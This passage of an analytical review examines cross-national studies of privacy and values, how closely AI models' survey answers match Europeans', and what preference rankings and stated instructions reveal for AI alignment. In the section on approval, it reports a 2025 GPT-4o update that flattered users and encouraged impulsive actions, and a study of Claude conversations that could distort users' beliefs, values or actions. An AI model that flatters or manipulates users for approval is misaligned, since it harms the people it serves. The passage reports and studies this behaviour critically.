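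Even a much better sample would leave the causes unclear. Suppose 15 of 20 egalitarian countries have a general privacy law, but only five of 20 hierarchical ones do. Concern about privacy averages 5 in countries with a law and 4 in countries without one. The egalitarian countries will then average 4.75 and the hierarchical ones 4.25, but the difference will disappear if an analyst compares only countries that have a law, or only countries that don't. The law may have taught people to care about privacy, or egalitarian voters may have been more worried from the start and demanded the law. The figures would be the same in either case.

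Laws that a country adopts for outside reasons could help separate these explanations. Bellman and colleagues note that Canada, Australia and New Zealand passed privacy laws expressly to keep trading with the European Union. If laws shape attitudes, privacy concern should then have changed more in those countries than in similar countries without a new law. Testing this would require surveys from before and after the laws passed, but Bellman and colleagues had only one.

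The evidence about culture is also inconsistent. In 2000, Milberg and colleagues reported greater privacy concern in countries with higher scores for power distance, individualism and masculinity. Bellman and colleagues found the opposite for all three. Milberg and colleagues surveyed auditors rather than consumers, which may explain some of the conflict, since auditors may not worry much about other people's privacy.

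The results also depended on the statistical method. Hofstede's scores are correlated with one another, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of each. In their main analysis, Bellman and colleagues found no significant relationship between uncertainty avoidance and overall concern. When they applied the earlier method to their own data, uncertainty avoidance had a significant negative relationship with concern, as in the 2000 study.

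### Who locks their Twitter account

*Privacy protection and self-disclosure across societies* (Liang, Shen and Fu, 2016) studied privacy across countries using Twitter account settings instead of surveys. The researchers generated random account numbers, found 3.3 million valid accounts, and recorded whether each had location tagging turned on and whether it was protected, meaning that only followers the owner approved could read its posts.

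These are real choices. Twitter accounts everywhere started out public, with location tagging off, so different defaults cannot explain a difference between countries.

About 5.4 percent of the accounts were protected, ranging from 2 percent in Russia to 15 percent in Singapore. Location tagging ranged from 6.6 percent in Russia to 18 percent in Kenya. Countries with supposedly similar cultures, such as China, Taiwan and Japan, had different rates of protection.

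The researchers could place only 473,441 accounts, 14 percent of the total, in one of the 104 societies they compared. They relied on the locations people wrote in their profiles, and the most private users are presumably the least likely to write one. To compensate, they gave more weight to accounts that resembled those without a location. This brought the overall share of protected accounts back to 5.4 percent, but individual countries' figures may still be wrong. Some countries also had as few as 150 users, which implies a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points at the average rate.

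Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's individualism and whether its users protect their accounts, but their large sample doesn't settle the question. Only 82 societies had Hofstede scores, so this test had 82 cases rather than hundreds of thousands. The data are consistent with odds of protection anywhere from about 26 percent lower to about 51 percent higher in the most individualistic society (score of 91) than in the least (score of 6).

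Even the top of that range would raise the average rate only from 5.4 to about 8 percent, far less than the actual gap between Russia and Singapore. Individualism might therefore have some effect, but it is unlikely to be the main reason countries differ.

Internet access was a better predictor. The odds of protection were about a third lower in a society with 80 percent of people online than in one with 20 percent, other things being equal. Liang and colleagues suggest that where few people are online, those who are tend to belong to an elite that knows more about privacy. If so, Twitter users differed between countries partly because different kinds of people used Twitter, and the gap should shrink as more people go online. The researchers had no data on users' education or income, so they could not test this explanation directly.

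The researchers also found that people in uncertainty-avoiding countries were slightly less likely to protect their accounts. They thought this contradicted earlier surveys, which they describe as showing more privacy concern in such countries, and suggested that concern and behaviour might be different things. But they cite surveys by Bellman and Milberg, and Bellman and colleagues found no significant relationship between uncertainty avoidance and overall concern and report that Milberg's team found a negative one. The apparent cross-national privacy paradox may therefore come from a misreading of earlier research. The main exception is that Bellman and colleagues, after adjusting for privacy law, found more worry about the security of online transactions in uncertainty-avoiding countries.

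The relationship between two behaviours can also differ across countries. Overall, 38.1 percent of protected accounts had location tagging on, compared with 8.0 percent of public ones. Liang and colleagues interpret this to mean that people share more once they control who can see their posts. Alternatively, people who find one of these settings may be more likely to find the other.

The gap in tagging between protected and public accounts was much larger in the most collectivistic societies (32 percentage points, after adjustment) than in the most individualistic ones (7 points, not significant). Liang and colleagues argue that collectivists distinguish more sharply between insiders and outsiders, so an approved audience makes more difference to them. But individualistic countries also tend to be richer and better connected, and the model did not allow the gap to vary with internet access,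 so the pattern may have little to do with how people see insiders.

### World Values Survey indices and Schwartz's portraits

Claims about broader values face the same problems. Researchers often combine answers from the World Values Survey into indices of, for example, how traditional or secular a country is. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reports that Alemán and Woods (2016) concluded that these indices lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. The lack of configural invariance is serious because it suggests that the questions do not reflect a single common value everywhere.

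On this evidence, a researcher might use the indices to study Sweden and Canada but should not put Pakistan on the same scale. Welzel would defend such indices by pointing to their links with wealth and democracy, but those links are weak evidence about any particular pair of countries.

The conclusion also applies only to the indices, and not to GlobalOpinionQA, which compares answers to individual World Values Survey questions.

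Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire has a better record, at least in Europe. Each question describes a fictional person who cares about something, such as being rich or following tradition, and respondents say how much that person is like them. The European Social Survey includes a 21-question version. Wightman and colleagues say this version reaches metric invariance, citing a 2008 study of 20 countries by Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz and a later one by Bilsky and colleagues.

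By the standards of Leitgöb and colleagues and other methodologists, metric invariance is enough to compare relationships across countries. A researcher can ask whether older people care more about tradition than younger people do, and whether that difference is larger in Poland than in Portugal. But the researcher can't conclude from metric invariance alone that Poles care more about tradition on average than the Portuguese do.

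Even if national averages were comparable, they might reveal little about individuals. Wightman and colleagues describe a long dispute about this. Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues argued in 2021 that nations shape values more strongly than demographic groups within them do.

The two sides are partly describing the same data differently. Suppose people's scores for tradition have a standard deviation of 1 within every country, and the countries' averages have a standard deviation of 0.35. Country then explains only 11 percent of the variation between individuals. Yet two countries one standard deviation above and below the international average differ by 0.7 points, a large gap between national averages. A random person from the higher country will value tradition more than a random person from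 the lower one about 69 percent of the time, so guessing individuals' values from their nationality will often give the wrong answer.

### Agreement with AI models in 30 countries

Wightman and colleagues examined how much people's agreement with AI models depends on their nationality. They used the European Social Survey's 2023 and 2024 interviews with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek 47 of the survey's questions, including Schwartz's portraits and questions on trust, climate change and gay rights. They asked each model every question 20 times in English and used its most common answer. They left out questions that any model consistently refused to answer.

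For each question, they calculated how closely a person's answer matched a model's:

agreement = 1 − (distance between the two answers) / (number of possible answers)

If a person and a model choose answers one step apart on a question with five possible answers, their agreement is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Averaging over all the questions gives one score for each pair of person and model. Across the whole sample, average agreement ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the model.

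The models' answers were closest to those of people in Sweden and furthest from those of people in Bulgaria. The difference in agreement was 0.09, equivalent to people's answers being almost half a step further from the model's on every five-answer question. This was larger than the gap between any two groups defined by a single personal characteristic, such as income or religion.

For most models, country alone explained between 15 and 22 percent of the variation in agreement between individuals, though the full range ran from 7.3 percent for Mistral Large to 27.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Country explained about as much as, or more than, all 15 personal characteristics together. Country and those characteristics combined explained between 27.8 percent (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8 percent (Claude Opus 4.7), so most of the variation remained unexplained for every model.

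Several of the personal differences followed social class:

- People with more education generally agreed more with the models, and those with doctorates agreed the most.
- People who found it easiest to live on their household income scored 0.0385 higher than those who found it hardest.
- Non-religious people scored higher than religious people. Among religious groups, Protestants had the highest scores and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians the lowest, a gap of 0.051.

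Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and gay rights may explain some of the religious gap, because the models usually either supported equal rights or refused to answer. A different set of questions might therefore have produced a smaller gap.

Sweden might score higher than Bulgaria simply because more Swedes have degrees or high incomes. But when the researchers reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of people, the differences between countries hardly changed. For GPT-5.5, for example, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.0249 to 0.0241. The reweighting did not fully even out religious denomination, however, so religion may account for more of the differences between countries than these figures suggest.

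Country explained much less of the variation for most models when the researchers used only Schwartz's 21 portraits. Europeans in different countries may therefore share many abstract values but disagree about policies, institutions and current issues. A developer who wants an assistant to respect "European values" would find different national differences depending on which set of questions they used.

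The invariance research on the World Values Survey and on Schwartz's portraits, which Wightman and colleagues cite as part of their case for comparing countries, supports such comparisons less than they suggest. The portraits make up fewer than half of the questions, and metric invariance does not make averages comparable. Agreement scores depend on the level of people's answers, so a translation that shifts those answers can change the scores. On a question with six possible answers, a translation that moved everyone's answers half a step further from the model's would lower agreement by 0.083, almost as much as the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria.

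But translations could produce the whole gap only if they pushed answers away from the models' answers on nearly every question. That seems unlikely, because the questions cover many subjects and their scales run in different directions.

Response styles are a more plausible problem. If a model always picks the middle of a seven-point scale, its agreement will be 0.86 with someone who answers 3 or 5, but only 0.57 with someone who answers 1 or 7. A country whose people avoid extreme answers will therefore appear to agree with the model more, whatever they believe. Wightman and colleagues found that this could influence the results for some models, including Mistral Large, which often chose the midpoint, but that it did not explain the main pattern.

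Two countries can also agree equally with a model and still differ from each other. If a model answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, a country where everyone answers 3 and a country where everyone answers 7 will have the same agreement score, although their people are four points apart. The study therefore shows whose stated views the models' answers resemble, but may understate how much the countries differ. The researchers also collected the models' answers in English, and a Bulgarian who writes to a model in Bulgarian may get different ones.

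A statistical model that let the relationship between personal characteristics and agreement vary by country predicted agreement only moderately better than one that assumed the same relationship everywhere. Education and income therefore seem to be related to agreement in similar ways in most of Europe. The survey included no country in Africa, South Asia or Latin America, so the pattern may not hold there.

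### Grading the claims

The grades below apply to each claim as worded. "Untested" means that the available studies could not have shown the claim to be false.

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter users in some countries protected their accounts much more often than users in others | Supported | Researchers counted the same behaviour under the same default, though most accounts gave no usable location |
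| Who is online explains these differences better than individualism does | Supported in part | Internet access predicted protection and individualism did not, but nobody measured users' education or income |
| Internet users in different countries rank their privacy worries in the same order | Supported in part | The order matched, but only between Americans and one mixed international group |
| Privacy laws, rather than culture, cause differences in privacy concern | Untested | One survey cannot separate the effects of a law from its causes, and almost everyone in one legal group was American |
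| Some Middle Eastern and North African countries have more cautious users than others, judging by the Privacy-Defensive Behaviour Scale | Untested | The scale did not work as intended in the region |
| World Values Survey indices can compare countries | Supported in part | The evidence supports comparisons only among advanced post-industrial democracies |
| Schwartz's portraits can show how values relate to age or education across Europe | Supported | The questionnaire reached metric invariance |
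| Schwartz's portraits can show which European country values tradition most | Untested | Metric invariance does not make averages comparable |
| AI models agree more with people in some European countries than in others | Supported in part | The gap survived reweighting and checks for response style, but not a test of equal intercepts, and the models answered only in English |
| The Moral Machine's three clusters of countries reflect how people want cars to behave | Untested | Players could not choose to treat everyone equally |

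## What rankings of AI answers reveal

Wightman and colleagues compared AI models' answers with what people say in surveys. Developers train models partly on another kind of evidence, people's rankings of AI answers. A ranking shows which of the available answers someone liked best, but not why.

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether she should move back in with her ageing parents, and it gives her two replies. One stresses her duty to them, the other her career, and she picks the one about duty. She may value family over career, or she may have picked that reply because it was clearer or gave figures on the cost of home care. A developer who trains a model on her choice could teach it to stress family duty when she only wanted the figures.

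### People's reasons for preferring an answer

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) looked for such reasons in PRISM, the dataset in which people rated replies from several models during live conversations. They chose conversations about values or controversial issues, where values should matter most. Participants had also commented on the replies, and the researchers used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to label the reasons given in comments from 775 conversations. Some comments received more than one label.

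| Reason given | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Accurate or informative content | 29.5% |
| Good writing | 17.4% |
| Several points of view | 11.7% |
| Agreement with the person's values | 11.4% |

The researchers also used GPT-5.4 to identify the values in the preferred and rejected replies, and measured how far apart the two sets of values were. If values drove the ratings, people should have mentioned them more often as the gap widened. The shares mentioning values were 5.7, 15.5, 13.9 and 10.4 percent, from the quarter with the most similar values to the quarter with the least similar. If each quarter contains about 194 conversations, the fall from 15.5 to 10.4 percent could easily be chance, but the initial rise probably is not. Values may matter more once replies differ noticeably, with no sign of a further increase after that.

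Yao and colleagues conclude that general quality shapes these preferences more than values do, but their evidence shows only that people mention quality more often. They instructed GPT-5.4 not to guess at unstated reasons, so it counted a comment such as "this was really useful" as helpfulness even if the writer found the reply useful because it shared their view of abortion. The researchers also say that the labels do not identify what caused a preference. A better test would be to rewrite a reply to express a different value with the same facts, length and tone, and then count how many people changed their choice.

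People may agree on an answer for different moral reasons. Yao and colleagues describe two people in Singapore who considered whether neighbours should press residents to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. Both said it should be a personal choice, but one prioritised educating people with facts and using resources wisely, while the other prioritised people's freedom to choose how they live. They might well disagree about a publicity campaign urging everyone to use less electricity, and a developer who recorded only their shared answer could not predict that disagreement. The researchers chose the case as an illustration, so it does not show how often people agree for different reasons.

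### General values and particular situations

The Singapore case comes from Re3Culture, a dataset that Yao and colleagues built to avoid inferring values from preferences. They recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants picked questions that they considered realistic, important in their culture and likely to get a different answer elsewhere. For each question, they ranked the values that mattered and then wrote an answer, once from their own point of view and once from what they took to be their community's. The two sets of results were similar but not identical, and an ordinary ranking of AI answers does not show which point of view a person took.

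Participants also completed the 21-question version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. The researchers used each person's answers to predict which of two values that person would rank higher in a particular situation. The predictions were right about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Some of this weakness must be measurement error. Each prediction concerned one person's ranking on one question, which is as unreliable as a single privacy choice. GPT-5.4 also had to sort the values people named into Schwartz's ten categories, and any mistakes would have lowered the accuracy. People's own questionnaires predicted their rankings better than questionnaires from people with very different general values did, so a person's own questionnaire does contain some information about their rankings.

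But priorities also changed with the subject. Averaged across the four countries, conformity had more weight than self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153). In questions about personal life choices, self-direction had about three times the weight of conformity (0.361 against 0.115). If a developer learned from a survey that people in a country value conformity, and trained an assistant to stress it on every subject, the assistant would probably give many of them unwelcome advice about their careers.

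On the Schwartz questionnaire, demographic groups within a country differed by 0.306 points on average, almost as much as countries differed from each other (0.354). Chance probably inflates the within-country figure more, because the demographic groups are smaller than the national samples.

### Answers that nobody could choose

A ranking also depends on which replies are offered. Some people who tell an assistant "I'm struggling with a loss" would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every reply offered is secular, their rankings cannot reveal this difference. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, a paper by researchers at Meta, tested how often this happens.

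They first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and picked one of four replies to each. One reply was the default from Meta's Llama model. The researchers had prepared the other three, a balanced one and one for each end of a scale of values. Most of the requests used one of two scales derived from the World Values Survey:

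- traditional values, such as religion, against secular and rational ones
- survival values, meaning economic and physical security, against self-expression, meaning individual autonomy

Choosing a traditional or survival reply scored 0, a balanced reply 0.5, and a secular or self-expression reply 1. In every country, people's average scores clustered near the middle but spread widely in all directions.

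Part of that spread is noise. If the requests were divided evenly between the two scales, each person answered about seven on each. Someone who picked among the three prepared replies at random would score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. A group of people answering this way would therefore appear to differ in their values, even though their choices were random.

The replies of 21 AI models to the same requests were much more uniform. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values. The researchers report that the models' replies align with only 41 percent of human preferences. This figure is the share of people who scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models, not how often models gave people the reply they wanted. The models' lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models leaned the other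 way in Hindi.

Developers often create a menu of replies by having a model answer the same request several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. On average, only 15 percent of the four-reply menus made this way included a traditional reply, and 30 percent included a survival one. A one-sentence instruction asking a single model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised these shares to 60 and 53 percent.

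The researchers then tested whether a model could learn an unusual preference from standard menus of replies. They took prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge play a rater who always chose, for example, the more traditional reply. Models fine-tuned on the judge's choices among PRISM's original replies hardly changed. When models were fine-tuned on choices from more varied menus, the same judge preferred their replies to the original models' about 70 to 90 percent of the time. Because one judge both made the choices and scored the results, the experiment isolates the effect of the menu but does not show how people would react.

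This offers another explanation for what Yao and colleagues found in PRISM. People may have rarely mentioned values because the replies they were choosing between rarely differed in values.

A narrow set of replies can also hide real disagreement between countries. Suppose 60 percent of people in country A and 20 percent in country B want a religious reply to the message about loss. If all four replies are secular, people in both countries may rank the clearest one first, and an analyst will find no difference. The Moral Machine's missing option could have the opposite effect, creating an apparent difference between countries that agreed.

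The Meta team used sets of more varied replies to build Community Alignment, its public dataset of comparisons. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and people explained their choice in 44 percent of them. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of replies, so researchers can study how people disagree about them.

### Writing criteria as well as ranking answers

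In CoVal, the dataset from OpenAI's 2025 study, people could ask for something that none of the answers contained. For each prompt, they rated six ready-made criteria and any they added themselves. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the Islamic context. A ranking might have hidden this disagreement, because people with either view could have put the same well-sourced answer first.

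The criteria have weaknesses too. The six ready-made ones may have steered people towards concerns they would not have raised themselves, and when a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it.

Hitzig and colleagues turned the criteria into a score for each answer. Each criterion an answer meets adds its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. For example, a criterion that 16 people rated 6 on average adds 6 × 2 = 12 points, while one rated 8 by its author alone adds 8. They then divided the total by the highest possible score. A simpler version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria for each prompt and scores the answer by the share it meets.

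To test the scores, the researchers recruited 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, to rank answers to 140 of the prompts. Each ranking compared three answers: the earlier favourite, one rewritten to meet the criteria, and one rewritten to be more helpful in general. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, but the scores matched the group's overall ranking for about 75 percent of pairs.

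The two figures differ because the first counts each person's choice, while the second combines everyone's rankings of a prompt's answers into one order before comparing it with the scores. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 70 percent of people prefer one and 30 percent the other. If the scores favour the majority's choice in 75 percent of pairs, the share of individual choices they predict is:

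0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

Each answer has one score for everybody, so even scores that matched the majority every time would predict only 70 percent of individual choices. The 75 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the scores serve people who disagree with the majority. If one country's participants made up 5 percent of the total, they could reverse all their rankings and the overall order would barely change.

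The 75 percent may also be partly due to how the researchers rewrote the answers. On the four original answers, the scores matched the crowd's order for only about 60 percent of pairs, even though those answers varied more in their scores, which should have made them easier to put in order.

### Past choices against written instructions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two kinds of evidence directly. They asked 267 people in the United States to make 13 choices between lotteries, such as between a sure sum and an 80 percent chance of a larger one. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose similar lotteries for them, and made 13 new choices themselves. Any of these tasks could determine their bonus, so they had reason to take each one seriously. The researchers varied the information they gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 about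 each person and counted how many of the new choices it predicted correctly.

| What Claude knew about the person | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Past choices did better than instructions, but the three-point gap was only 0.4 of a question out of 13. Two past choices were enough for Claude to match the instructions if they came from the harder questions or from those designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory. In the easy questions, one lottery was plainly better, so nearly everyone made the same choice and their answers revealed little.

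Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mostly to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. Claude's own descriptions support this, since they predicted almost as well as the choices did. Those descriptions were also more than six times as long as people's instructions, which averaged 239 characters. People might close some of the gap by writing more, or by correcting a draft that an AI wrote from their choices.

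Results varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. Choices predicted better for 46 percent of participants and instructions for 28 percent, and the two tied for the rest. Participants also said which of the two the AI should use. Leaving out ties, 56 percent picked the one that predicted better for them, which is not significantly more than the 50 percent expected by chance. But with about 195 people, the true figure could be as high as 63 percent. Thirteen questions are also too few to establish which method is better for a particular person, so some participants may have picked the better method even though it did worse on these questions.

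When a user's choices and instructions conflict, an AI that has both must decide which to follow, and models differ in this. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Two companies could therefore collect the same evidence from a user and build assistants that treat her differently.

The experiment favours choices because it scores both methods by how well they predict further choices. Suppose someone writes, "Never gamble when I can have a sure amount", and later gambles twice. The experiment counts her instruction as wrong both times, although she may regard the gambles as lapses and want the AI to prevent them. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when the two kinds of evidence differ, for example because of present bias or social desirability.

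Lotteries also differ from most questions about how AI should behave, because a lottery choice affects only the chooser's own money and she can make a similar choice again minutes later. A person who says whether an assistant should discuss contraception with teenagers is proposing a rule for other people, and she may never face a choice that would test her answer. A study in one country cannot show whether the gap is similar elsewhere, because schooling may affect how easily people put their preferences into words, and a model may understand instructions better in English than in Amharic.

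### Approval in the moment

Approval of an answer can also fade. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. The small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. It began to withdraw the update on April 28.

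In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The ratings may not have been the only cause, because the update also changed how the model used its memory and more recent data. It is also unclear whether the users who had liked the model changed their minds. The episode shows a conflict between users' approval and OpenAI's judgement more clearly than it shows one between people's earlier and later views.

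Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about users' later views in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. In one common pattern, people asked Claude to write messages to a partner or relative and appeared to send them word for word. Some then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

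According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a person's beliefs, one in 2,100 their value judgements and one in 6,000 their actions. Claude made these classifications, and more than 95 percent of its ratings in a validation set were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test, because the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would pass unless more than 5 percent of the conversations were severe.

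To find out whether users liked such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The share fell below average when people appeared to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. People still rated conversations favourably when they appeared to have acted on false beliefs.

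The first result is a good reason not to treat a thumbs-up as proof that an answer served someone well. The fall in ratings is weaker evidence that people change their minds, partly because of how the researchers identified these cases. One of their main signs that users had acted against their values was expressed regret, and people who regret following an answer are less likely to give it a thumbs-up. False beliefs could be identified from actions based on them, even if the user expressed no regret, which may explain why only those ratings stayed high. The researchers also compared different conversations instead of following the same people over time. A direct test would ask users to rate an answer when they receive it and again a few weeks after acting on it.

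The study also depends on the view that each person must discover her values for herself, so a user who regularly lets an AI decide what is right counts as at risk. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else is not harmful in itself, and say that high ratings for such conversations might reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Someone brought up to take moral questions to an elder or a priest might want a firm answer from an assistant, and might still be glad of it a year later.

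## Which preferences should count when they conflict

Researchers could accurately record everything a user chose, said and felt, and still disagree about whether an assistant should do as she asks. They would be disagreeing about whether her preferences have authority, meaning that they give an AI developer a reason to act on them.

Sometimes the facts are enough to settle which preference should count. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, mention energy companies that sell the same product under complicated tariffs. Customers often fail to find the cheapest one, and few people would object to calling this a mistake, because nobody wants to pay more for the same electricity. People don't agree in this way on how to rank privacy against convenience, or honesty against tact. For these cases, philosophers and economists have defended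 at least four views about which preferences should count.

### Choices, because people run their own lives

The case for following people's choices usually combines three premises:

1. A person knows more about her own life than a company or a government does.
2. She uses that knowledge when she makes choices that affect her.
3. Even when she chooses badly, nobody else is entitled to overrule her on matters that mainly concern her.

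The first two premises rely on a person's choice being evidence of what is good for her, so showing that she chose out of ignorance or habit can undermine them. The third is a moral claim that holds even if she chooses badly.

The best-known objection is that people may come to want only what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that deprived people can adapt to their situation and report more well-being than their circumstances warrant. According to *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, a study of young people who had rejected higher education, Elster was interested in how people talk themselves out of wanting something. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry more about people who have learned to ask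 for little. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2001) and related work, Nussbaum argues that satisfying preferences deformed by poverty or oppression does not make a person better off.

A defender of choice can reply that many of these people have not adapted. If a user switches as soon as a private assistant becomes available at the same price, she probably preferred privacy all along. On this view, she was badly off because she could not get what she preferred.

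The harder case is a user who turns down the private assistant because she thinks privacy is for important people. To overrule her, someone else has to decide which contented people are deluded. Adapting can also be sensible, as when a runner with a ruined knee comes to love swimming. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, notes that few commentators want to disregard adaptive preferences completely. The objection is therefore a reason to give choices less authority, but not to ignore them, and it is strongest when whoever restricted the options also profits from the result.

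AI products may change what their users want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a developer who aims only to satisfy expressed preferences cannot tell a system that respects people from one that gets them to comply by shaping their wants. For example, a company could raise its satisfaction scores by improving its assistant, but it could also raise them by getting people used to a worse one.

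### When the same person chooses both ways

People who accept the authority of choices still have to decide what to do when those choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious rule. They distinguish the available options from the "ancillary conditions" of the choice, such as the default, the wording or the time of day. These conditions may affect a person's behaviour, but an outside adviser would treat them as irrelevant. Option A counts as better than option B only if, under any of these conditions, she never chooses B when A is available.

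They hold that choices arguably deserve respect "because they are choices", and do not claim to uncover a hidden preference. They prove that the rule never ranks options in a circle, and that any rule that ranks more pairs must sometimes overrule a choice.

Suppose a user can choose among four settings for an assistant's memory: off, ask each time, keep conversations for a month, or keep them permanently. How she ranks these settings depends on which one is the default.

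| Default | Her ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Off | Off, ask each time, keep for a month, keep for good |
| Keep for good | Keep for a month, ask each time, keep for good, off |

The four settings make six pairs, and the two rankings agree on only two of them, since she always ranks "ask each time" and "keep for a month" above "keep for good". The rule therefore excludes keeping conversations for good, which is useful if that is the company's default, but it cannot rank the other three settings against each other. Testing more defaults or wordings could increase the number of pairs the rule cannot rank, but never reduce it.

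The gift-card experiment by Acquisti, John and Loewenstein suggests how often this happens with actual choices. About 52 percent of shoppers chose privacy over $2 when they started with the anonymous card, but only about 10 percent did when they started with the other card. So at most 10 percent would choose privacy whichever card they started with, and at most 48 percent would always choose the money. For the remaining shoppers, at least 42 percent, the rule doesn't settle whether privacy is worth $2.

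*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) recommends similar restraint in combining different people's preferences, using only the partial ranking they all share. Among thousands of users in several countries, a single dissenter would leave a pair of options unranked.

Infante and colleagues call Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule "rather unhelpful". Bernheim and Rangel accept that it needs refining, and suggest discarding choices that people made without understanding their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left, but nobody should infer that they want to be run over. A company could similarly discard the settings of users who, when asked, do not know that their assistant has a memory. This would help only where the conflict comes from ignorance, and the shoppers presumably understood both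 cards.

### Statements, because some questions are public

A user's choice of memory setting mainly affects her and does not reveal which rule she wants for everyone. She can say which rule she wants and, if she has considered the matter, give reasons that other people can examine. On this view, considered statements should carry more weight than choices when the matter is public.

The philosopher Mark Sagoff, writing about environmental policy, distinguished what people want as consumers from what they judge right as citizens. Someone who opposes building in a wilderness is saying what she thinks her community should do, and Sagoff thought economists were wrong to treat her opinion as a personal want with a price.

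*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparable case. A developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The same people might oppose such a model once they consider the law and the writers. The paper calls the first answer a welfare preference, which concerns only the person's own benefit, and the second an all-things-considered preference. Stated preferences can be of either kind, and a survey that asks "Would you enjoy it?" elicits only welfare preferences.

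Critics reply that people can state a preference without living with its consequences. A person can tell a pollster that companies should delete everyone's data without having to use a worse assistant if the rule makes hers worse. She may also repeat whatever opinion is respectable where she lives, particularly if an interviewer or a relative is listening.

Stated preferences can be informative even when people have little at stake in their answers. One voter among millions has almost no chance of deciding an election, yet few people conclude that her vote doesn't reflect her preferences. Having little at stake personally may even make it easier to think about what is fair. A more serious objection is that people may state preferences to fit in, but they also buy and display things for that reason. Pollsters can reduce both problems by letting people answer in private and telling them what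 trade-offs a rule would involve.

A sincere and well-informed majority can still be unjust. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most of the people who judge AI answers do not notice a certain kind of discrimination, a model trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm. There is a strong case for considering stated preferences when setting public rules, but a majority's stated preferences do not settle what a company may do to a minority.

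### What people would want if they knew more

When a person's choices conflict with her stated preferences, many philosophers and economists defer to what she would want under better conditions rather than to either one. They point out that people want many things because of what they believe about them. If a belief is false, satisfying the want may not give the person what she was after. Her corrected preference is still her own, so an adviser who follows it is not imposing someone else's standard.

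The economist John Harsanyi held that a person's true preferences are those she would have if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully in a suitable state of mind. The philosopher Peter Railton suggested asking instead what a fully informed version of the person would want for her as she actually is. These two standards can conflict. A user who knew everything about data security might enjoy managing thirty privacy switches, but would probably advise her actual self, who is busy and uninformed, to use an assistant with only one.

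Nobody can observe what users would want if they knew more. A company that claims to act on those preferences is guessing at them, and it has an interest in what it concludes.

Infante and colleagues go further and doubt that people always have an underlying preference to guess. They criticise what Hausman calls preference purification, in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. In one of their examples, students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. Even if we treat the gap as a mistake, we can't tell from it whether the first figure is too high or the second too low.

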